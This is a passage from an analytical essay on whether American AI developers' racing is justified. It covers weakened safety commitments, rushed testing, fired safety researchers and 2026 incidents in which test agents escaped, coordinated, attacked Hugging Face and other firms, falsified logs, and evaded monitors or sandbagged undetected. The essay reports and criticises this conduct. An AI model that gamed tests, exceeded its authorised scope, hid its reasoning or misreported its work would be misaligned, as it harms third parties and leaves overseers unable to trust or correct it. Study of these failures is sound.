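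The charge of forfeiture also has some merit, though more with respect to competition with other American companies than with China. Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. If so, its example could also lead them to weaken their commitments, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to do that. A company that helped lower the industry's standards could not then cite those low standards as its reason for continuing. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already made their safeguards conditional on other companies' actions about a year before version 3.0. When each company's promise lapses if another's does, one defection can release all the others, including those that would have preferred to keep their word. None of this plausibly affected the Chinese government's plans.

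Whether a revision is a lapse depends on its reason and timing. Deleting a promise to halt because halting has become expensive is a lapse, since the promise was meant only for that situation. It is a lapse even if the company had no better choice, unless the company also stops citing its caution as a reason to let it race. Making a safeguard conditional on what competitors do is a lapse for dangers like loss of control, where competitors' conduct doesn't reduce the company's own risk. It is less clearly a lapse for misuse.

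Moving a safety threshold is a lapse if the company does it as its models approach the threshold and offers no evidence that the old one was in the wrong place. By this standard, the 2024 change to the testing interval was not a lapse. Anthropic abolished the junior-researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had reached it. That was a lapse, although the sabotage report makes it less serious.

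Added transparency repairs some of the damage to accountability. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the board and the Trust must now approve the Risk Report, and the company must explain how it compared itself with its competitors. Outsiders can also follow the Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months early, the company met its goal of building an automated system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. But Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself, and the policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances. A Risk Report is also a poor substitute for a commitment to stop. Williams and Freund expect that if Anthropic reports an unacceptably high risk and releases the model anyway, the public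 will react much less strongly than it would have to a broken promise.

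## Rushed releases and sidelined safety teams

Whether a company keeps its remaining promises depends largely on its safety staff, who run the tests and are usually the first to see that a model is dangerous. They need time, computing power, and executives who will accept a delay when the results are bad. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, whose employees have talked to reporters for years, so the lack of similar reports about other companies proves little.

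### How a model reaches the public

A frontier model takes months to train, and safety staff usually begin capability tests before training ends. They test, for instance, whether the model could help an amateur make a weapon or could break into a computer network on its own. A low score on the first attempt means little, because the same model may do much better with good tools and a patient tester. Most of the testing time goes into finding out how much better it can do under those conditions.

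The company may then give early access to outside testers such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The company publishes the results in a system card (some companies say model card), which describes the model's abilities, dangers and safeguards. Executives then decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy has left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The people who run the tests can object to a release but can't stop it.

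A company's employees and automated agents often use a model for weeks before the public does. This matters a great deal for loss of control, though hardly at all for misuse, since criminals can't reach the model yet. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test, so withholding the model from the public would not have stopped them.

### From six months to a few days

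OpenAI gave its safety testers six months with GPT-4, which it released in 2023. In May 2024 they had nine days with GPT-4o, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing a Financial Times investigation, reports that by April 2025 testers often had only days, sometimes less than a week. The word "reckless" came from someone testing a model at the time. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the work faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

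These figures look somewhat worse than they are, because GPT-4o was a smaller advance over its predecessor than GPT-4 was and so needed less testing. Automation can also reasonably speed up tests that consist of questions with known answers. It works poorly for tests on people, such as the long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported, so a company that allows only a week for testing rules out that kind of evidence from the start.

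Two other companies released models in 2025 before they published the safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March and published the model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model's safety, but anybody could use it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, though outsiders could not yet see the results. Both companies have since done better, publishing cards with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 in November 2025. The late cards show that both companies were willing to have the public rely on tests it couldn't see, but they don't show that either company skipped its tests.

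A more serious case came to light in September 2026. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no safeguards. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them, but needed to move faster on security.

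Reporters saw the messages, so the story doesn't rest on anyone's memory. It is less certain that better monitoring would have stopped the attack. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in late October that its new monitors, run on a replay of the breach, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. An attack is easier to catch when you already know how it went, so 30 hours is probably an overestimate. But the result suggests that the company could have built what the two employees were asking for. Twenty House Democrats complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier congressional letter left out the warnings.

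No comparable emails have emerged from Google, Meta or Anthropic, although The New York Times notes that models from all three also escaped from tests and attacked other systems. Their safety staff may have received better answers, or similar emails may exist that nobody has leaked.

### What a hurried release buys

Outsiders seldom learn why a company cut safety work short, but in this case they learned that it did so to meet the release date. Racing therefore caused the added danger, which counts against the company more than a fault it would have had even without racing.

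In the illustrative example, expected harm is 0.26 higher if the rival is first than if the American side is. Suppose that releasing a model on time, instead of a month late, raises the American chance of being first from 79.5% to 80%. That half-point gain reduces expected harm by 0.005 × 0.26, or 0.0013. But the extra danger from hurrying applies in the 80% of cases where the American side is first. Hurrying therefore reduces expected harm overall only if it adds less than roughly one chance in 600 of a catastrophe in those cases.

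Nine days of testing for GPT-4o may well have met that standard, since nobody seriously thinks the model could have escaped human control. It's much harder to believe that OpenAI met it in 2026, when it ran lightly monitored tests on models capable of breaking into other companies' servers.

Even the half-point may be generous, because it isn't clear that releasing a product does much to beat China. A developer gets most of a model's research advantage as soon as its own staff can use it. Releasing the model to the public brings in revenue, which pays for the next round of chips, and helps the company against its American competitors. It also gives Chinese laboratories something to copy, if Anthropic is right about distillation. A developer that delays a release by two months for more testing loses money and perhaps customers, but little of its lead over China.

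Some forfeiture applies here too. Executives who say a test must end because the release is due are appealing to a deadline they set. Competitors' plans may have influenced the date, but the company can move it, whereas it can't change the Chinese government's ambitions. On Robinson's view, the company may still release the model if doing so is the lesser evil on the day. But if it scheduled only a week for the decision, it is at fault for the lack of time.

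### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", compute being the processing power used for AI research.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that amount. It got an ordinary share of a budget that the company revised every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more chips between revisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

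One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The choice matters because the pledge covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had spread it evenly while its total compute doubled every year, the team's share of the total would have fallen from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth. OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it kept its pledge.

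The sources disagree about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman and lost the struggle that followed. A sixth said the team had been short of compute from the start, which would mean OpenAI never budgeted for what it had promised. If the other five are right, the team's compute depended on Sutskever's relationship with Altman.

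Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved their team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would put more weight on testing the models it was developing and less on theories about future ones. Researchers disagree about which approach works better. But the team existed because a system much cleverer than its testers may be able to fool them, and more testing of today's models doesn't address that worry.

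By August about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, according to Fortune. Some of them, including Leike and the co-founder John Schulman, continued their work at Anthropic. Their moves fit Amodei's claim that a careful company attracts careful people, but also left OpenAI with fewer such people.

### Who is in charge of safety at OpenAI

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that two years later, in July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left and the company put safety and research under one vice president. Safety staff who work beside the people designing a model can influence it early, whereas a separate department may see it only when it is nearly finished. But the same person is now responsible for both releasing models and holding them back.

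A dispute soon afterwards shows how this can work in practice. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in Hindustan Times, describes a disagreement over METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure that outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would not get enough access. Glaese's concern was legitimate, but it meant that the executive responsible for safety was arguing to protect the company's secrets. METR did get in, though for a limited inquiry, and published a damaging report.

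In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper and the company agree on most of the facts: separate leaders now handle cyber and biological risks within existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, whom it had not previously named in that role. Constantin objects that no single team sees the whole picture any longer. Jain's position partly answers this objection, because one person still does. How much her oversight matters depends on whether she can stop a release, which OpenAI did not make clear in its reply.

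### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had been looking for the source of a press report that Astra, its newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Investigators asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in some of their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit.

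Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. The proposal asked companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

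OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said their investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but declined to give details. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and why this justified firing them.

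OpenAI may be telling the truth. Companies often have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and a company in a race has to guard its designs because a stolen design can wipe out its lead. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recalls that in April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, himself a critic of the companies' security, over an alleged leak that he disputed. Anthropic also protects its design secrets by letting staff share information with METR but not the architecture of its models.

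This exposes a conflict in the case for racing. A developer must keep its designs secret to stay ahead of China, but it must let outsiders examine them to be more accountable than China, at least when the design itself is the danger, as when a new architecture hides a model's reasoning. Clear written rules about what staff may tell auditors would ease the conflict, and Korbak has asked for them. Without such rules, staff have to guess which conversations could get them fired, and Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. If so, the firings have made OpenAI less able to catch safety problems early, even if they were deserved.

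### Two resignations at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton left Anthropic within about two weeks of each other in 2026. Coxon's departure drew far more attention, but he had not worked on safety. He did pretraining research at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026. He moved because he thought Anthropic was more careful, and he resigned on 8 September. He wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself.

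Jacob Coxon considers Anthropic's efforts genuine and did not claim that it had hidden a test result or overruled its safety staff. He thinks no company can build superintelligence responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he told his managers about his worries and considered moving to a safety role before he left. In October he told the New York City Council that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet".

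Benton worked on safety at Anthropic until late August, when he left to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he blames competition for pushing "every frontier company to underinvest in safety". He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He complains that outsiders can't see enough to judge, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He does not describe a release that safety staff tried and failed to stop, or any particular decision he thought wrong.

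Like Coxon and Benton, Anthropic says that competition forced it to weaken its promises and that it would like the whole industry to slow down. The two disagree with the company about whether taking part in the race makes things better. Coxon came to feel that even safety work at Anthropic would make him complicit in it, which is close to what Williams thought George should feel about the weapons laboratory. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton and has stayed at Anthropic, confirmed on the day of Coxon's resignation that people there really believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence obey people.

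### How much a resignation proves

People who resign in protest are probably more worried than their colleagues, and few of those who leave publish their reasons. The people who stay are no more neutral. Many hold shares, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when Coxon left. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back a departing employee's vested shares for criticising the company, and Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that he was embarrassed by it. Silence from people who left while the provision was in force is very weak evidence that all was well.

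Testimony is strongest when it runs against the speaker's interest, as Hubinger's seems to, though this isn't certain. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, observes that industry leaders who speak about these risks also have competitive, financial and political interests, and that the percentages they give are subjective guesses. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises the product's power. Still, Hubinger's statement establishes that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately.

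The missing base rate is a bigger problem. Suppose a careful company of a certain size averages one public resignation in protest a year, and a dangerous one averages three. If the resignations happen independently, the chance of seeing a given number in one year is as follows.

| Protest resignations in a year | Careful company | Dangerous company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 22% |
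| 3 | 6% | 22% |

With these invented averages, one resignation in a year is evidence that the company is careful, two are almost no evidence either way, and three multiply the odds that it is dangerous by about 3.7. In the illustrative example, an outsider who starts with even odds needs evidence of about two to one against the company before racing stops being the lesser evil, so three resignations would be enough. But nobody knows the real averages. Careful companies might even average more resignations than dangerous ones, since a company with a reputation for caution hires people like Coxon, who chose it for that reason and are quicker to protest when it disappoints them.

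Petition signatures come a little closer to a base rate. Over the summer, 1,386 people signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang guessed that they were 8 to 10 percent of everyone working at the frontier developers, which implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. That is a large share of people to publicly ask for a brake on their own industry, though Amodei backed the same call, so signing was hardly rebellious at Anthropic. The signatures are also evidence only of concern about the industry's pace, and can't be used to judge which company treats its safety staff worst.

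### Better measures

Outsiders would learn more from figures that don't depend on who decides to speak, and companies could publish most of these without revealing secrets about their models.

| Measure | What is public | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work's share of compute | OpenAI's 2023 pledge, and its reported failure to meet it | Companies can relabel ordinary research as safety work |
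| Time from finished model to release | A few leaked figures for OpenAI | Automated tests are faster, and small updates need fewer |
| Who can block a release | Frameworks name the final decision-maker | Nobody may ever use the power |
| Releases blocked or delayed | Some in 2026 | A team that fixes problems early blocks less |
| Warnings raised, and what followed | Two ignored warnings at OpenAI | A frightened staff raises none |

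The power to block a release is the most direct measure of a safety team's influence, but an organisation chart may not show who has it. A head of safety may have a formal veto and never dare to use it, or may have no veto and still get her way because the chief executive trusts her. Releases that a company actually held back are better evidence, particularly where safety staff asked for the delay and the company lost money by it. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in the autumn of 2026, but only after incidents that had put the whole industry under scrutiny, so those delays are weaker evidence than one that nobody outside the company had asked for.

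Internal warnings are the best measure, provided that a company reports every one along with its response. Ignoring one warning out of two hundred is quite different from ignoring one out of three. Benton wants stricter reporting of incidents and near misses. Adding internal warnings to those reports would show outsiders how many there were in total, which they don't know now.

### What a sidelined team costs the racer

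It would be hard to show that OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team made a catastrophe more likely. The team might have failed even with a fifth of the company's compute, and some of its members have continued the work elsewhere. Sidelining a team therefore does little by itself to outweigh the case for racing. The ignored warnings about monitoring weigh more heavily because a breakout followed.

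A developer's claim that it can race carefully relies heavily on its employing some of the best safety researchers in the world. OpenAI has employed many of them, but this supports the claim only if the company listens to them. OpenAI denied a team the compute it had promised, and its executives put a release date ahead of two employees' warnings. It has also dismissed three safety researchers for reasons that outsiders can't check. The quality of its researchers is therefore no longer much of a reason to believe that its models are safe, which weakens OpenAI's case for racing even if all its models turn out to be harmless.

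Anthropic's case holds up better on this test. Nobody has reported that it deprived a safety team of resources or overruled one to meet a deadline, and neither of the two people who left accuses it of that. But if Benton is right that competition makes every company underinvest in safety, Anthropic's claim to be more careful than whoever would replace it depends on how much less it underinvests, and it has not published the figures that would show this.

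OpenAI's pledge also bears on forfeiture. In 2023 the company said publicly that it had no way to control a superintelligence and promised a fifth of its compute to finding one, but it didn't keep that promise. A developer that asks the public to accept some risk of losing control, because the alternative is a Chinese victory, is partly responsible for the size of that risk if it neglected research that might have reduced it. Alexander would rightly say that its choice today still depends on today's odds. But OpenAI can hardly claim that a fifth of its compute is too much to give safety research, since it once thought the problem deserved that share.

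## AI systems that acted outside their instructions

Companies decided to weaken promises and ignore warnings, but in 2026 their AI systems also began to do damage, breaking into computers that nobody had asked them to touch. These incidents bear on the case for racing more directly than a deleted promise does, because each was a small loss of control. They are also harder to use as evidence than they seem, because the company that reports the most incidents isn't necessarily the least safe.

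### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent (a copy of a model working by itself on a computer) gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. It launched tens of thousands of agents. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, but an unreleased research model caused most of the damage.

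METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials for the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

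The agents did all this to pass the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents soon got the right string by cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the string, so they gained nothing from the attack. Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably outside the task but carried on anyway. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of their own logs in about 7% of the runs it examined, though only on a small scale.

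Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The alert that uncovered the attack came on 19 July. By then, agents had attacked OpenAI's research systems and gained administrator access to part of them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it already had. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

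OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents began leaving notes for one another in May, and late that month an internal team noticed this and saw some agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online again. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the agents' message board. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that it overlooked or did not act on. OpenAI blames the models' alignment as much as its own security, according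 to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Its review found that probing forbidden systems and messaging other agents both became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that training had reinforced the probing.

METR acknowledges limits to its account. Two of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material. They had more than a thousand long logs to review and left much of the reading to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that while drafting they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their findings. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations, which could take months, to establish whether the models would have done worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's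 fixes would address the cause.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic tried to notify the organisations on 27 July but could reach only two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

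In each case Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the models with access. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models didn't have to get past a barrier to reach the internet. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued even after identifying the company as real in its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real.

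Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped. Weeks later it withdrew much of this assessment, after restarting the models from points partway through the attacks, sometimes with altered evidence, to see whether they would behave differently. Mythos 5 kept attacking until it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. The research model attacked again in most of the reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to reckless pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It still sees no sign that the agents coordinated, had goals beyond the task, or tried to hide anything.

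Anthropic also found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January. Its first search had missed the incident, but staff found the logs in August while collecting material for METR, which is to investigate all four cases. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported the fourth case on 10 September.

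| Incident | Who noticed first | From incident to the developer's discovery | From discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face | About a week | One or two days |
| Anthropic, first three | Anthropic | Up to almost four months | Six days |
| Anthropic, fourth | Anthropic, on a second look | About seven months | Under six weeks |

Both companies published fairly quickly once they knew. The long delays came earlier, when nobody was looking.

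Other developers have had incidents too. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has admitted its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. The New York Times also names Google, but gives no basis for ranking it. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one vendor links the cases at those three companies. If one vendor's mistakes can damage the safety records of several developers, their incidents are not independent evidence about each of them.

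The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates frontier models, reported a similar incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) describes unauthorised actions by agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during security evaluations. Outside testers are better placed than the companies to compare developers, because they can give every developer's model the same task under the same conditions and publish every result.

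### From incidents to relative safety

The number of incidents a company discloses depends on how many risky runs it carries out, how often those runs go wrong, how often the company notices, and how often it publishes what it notices. Only the rate at which runs go wrong measures how safe its systems are.

Suppose two developers each carry out 100,000 risky runs. The first developer's agents go wrong five times, and it notices four of these incidents and publishes all four. The second developer's agents go wrong twenty times, but it notices only four of these incidents and publishes one. The second developer's agents go wrong four times as often, but it has a quarter as many public incidents.

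Anthropic's history shows how much a developer's safety record depends on whether it looks for incidents. On 22 July, no one, including Anthropic, knew of any such incidents involving its models. Two days later three were known, and by September four, though its models had been behaving this way since January. If Anthropic had searched less, it would look safer. A developer that publishes nothing regardless of what happens would have an empty record whether or not its systems were safe, so that record gives outsiders no reason to revise their estimate of its safety. Critics of American companies therefore can't cite a rival's silence as evidence that the rival is safer, and defenders of racing can't cite it as evidence that the rival's systems are worse, though they can fairly call it a failure of accountability.

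Even a fully disclosed count of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of runs behind it. Anthropic's first three incidents took place in six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. Dividing all seven runs by the wider search gives one in 69 million, because that search included many transcripts from tasks with little chance of going wrong. When Anthropic simulated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 attack, that model did something severely harmful in about 80% of the runs. The low rates mostly reflect how rarely a model had both an opportunity to act outside its instructions and a task it couldn't finish. The 80% figure is more relevant to a critic of racing because it describes what the model does when it has both.

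Comparisons also depend on what is counted. Anthropic's four incidents outnumber OpenAI's one attack on Hugging Face, but they involved seven runs in total, while the attack involved about 700 agents. There is no agreed definition of an incident. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, which must include many trivial ones. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, when it had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegation.

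Differences in capability also distort the comparison. Of two equally misaligned models, the more capable one will do more harm, because it succeeds where the weaker one fails. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm, as misaligned as the one in July, could have caused catastrophic damage, and he worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. The same reasoning partly defends the developer that is racing today. The developer with the best models will tend to have the worst incidents, and a trailing rival may look harmless only because its agents aren't yet good enough to break into anything.

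But the protection is limited, because a rival that won the race would have models at least as capable as the racer's are now. A fair comparison would test the rival's methods on models that strong. Nobody knows how they would perform, so the racer can't assume that its own methods are better. A developer also chooses how strong a model to train before it knows how the model will behave.

It also matters whether an incident is evidence about one developer or about AI in general. In the illustrative example, racing lowers the expected harm from 0.301 to 0.197, an advantage of 0.104. If we conclude from the incidents that AI is more dangerous whoever builds it, and raise the chance of catastrophe by 0.10 for both sides, the expected harm becomes 0.287 with racing and 0.381 without, so the advantage shrinks only to 0.094. If instead the racer's hurry alone is responsible, and its chance of catastrophe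 rises from 0.10 to 0.20 only when it races, the advantage falls to 0.028.

So the most important evidence is about why an incident happened. There is a fair amount of it about OpenAI, where executives set aside the two warnings, staff let a suspicious run continue in June, and the company restarted its tests within two days of the July repair. There is less about Anthropic, and no one has shown that a deadline caused the misconfiguration. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections beforehand and reading the logs as they came in would have helped expose the problem, and a company under less pressure might have done both.

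Amodei's advice that every frontier developer should treat the Hugging Face attack as its own is hard to fault as a rule of conduct. Anthropic began its own review two days after OpenAI's announcement, and without that review the organisations its models had attacked might never have known. The advice needs more care as a claim about evidence, because developers can use it as an excuse. OpenAI's spokesman told NPR that California's lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge "that's been identified by every major AI lab". If that is true, no American developer can cite its agents' behaviour as proof that it is more careful than the American company that would replace it.

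The two companies' incidents still differed. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier, coordinated with one another, and tampered with some of their logs, all after staff had seen earlier warning signs. Anthropic's agents did none of these things, and its staff don't appear to have had comparable warnings. However, most of this comparison comes from Anthropic, whose first account of its own incidents turned out to be too favorable.

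### Better scores, less to see

Both companies report that their newer models behave better. OpenAI reported in *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released Astra in September, that Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. When OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in a set of very hard ExploitGym tasks, Sol usually took it and Astra never did.

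But the same document also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning, which contains incriminating material less often. When OpenAI told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

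A monitor may raise fewer flags because the model misbehaves less or because the monitor misses more. If a monitor that used to catch 80% of bad actions now caught 40%, flags would halve with no change in behaviour. Weaker monitoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Astra also did better on other tests. But in about half the runs of the test with the planted shortcut, Astra discussed in its reasoning how OpenAI would grade it, so its good behaviour may partly be a response to being tested.

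Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that it was in a simulation and could do no real harm. Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of the rebuilt scenarios, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic doesn't know how well the result applies to the real world.

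Even if the improvement is real, the danger may have grown. A fall from 80% to 30% cuts the rate of harmful behaviour by a factor of about 2.7, so expected harm falls only if the damage a model can do has grown by less than that. The July attack did very little economic damage, but Amodei thinks the swarm he fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. If he is even roughly right, the damage models can do is growing faster than their behaviour is improving.

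OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". After a thousand test runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 330 (the usual 95% bound is three divided by the number of runs). At that rate, about 60 of 20,000 agents would fail. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but the model's reasoning shows that it often recognises a test.

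### Whether catching incidents shows that oversight works

A more favourable view is that these incidents show oversight working. The companies found the behaviour in tests, before it could do serious damage, and told the public within days. They invited outside investigators, and METR praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both companies say the safeguards on their released products would have caught or blocked most of what happened. A supporter of racing could argue that it is better for accidents to happen in a country with this kind of scrutiny than in one where nobody would ever hear of them.

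This is partly right, but it mostly concerns what happened after the incidents. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's alert came only when the agents attacked OpenAI itself. OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, but staff allowed the run to continue. Anthropic found its incidents because a competitor's accident prompted it to search, and its pre-release audits gave no warning that its models were this misaligned. The companies have shown that they can reconstruct and explain an accident, which is valuable, but not that they can prevent one or reliably stop one in progress. An inquiry may not be possible after the kind of catastrophe that the case for racing has to weigh.

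The 20 September episode is the most useful test because OpenAI had tightened its security by then. California's complaint alleges that an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, much faster than the week it took in July. But according to the complaint, nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people intervened.

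### One incident, several, and what a company does next

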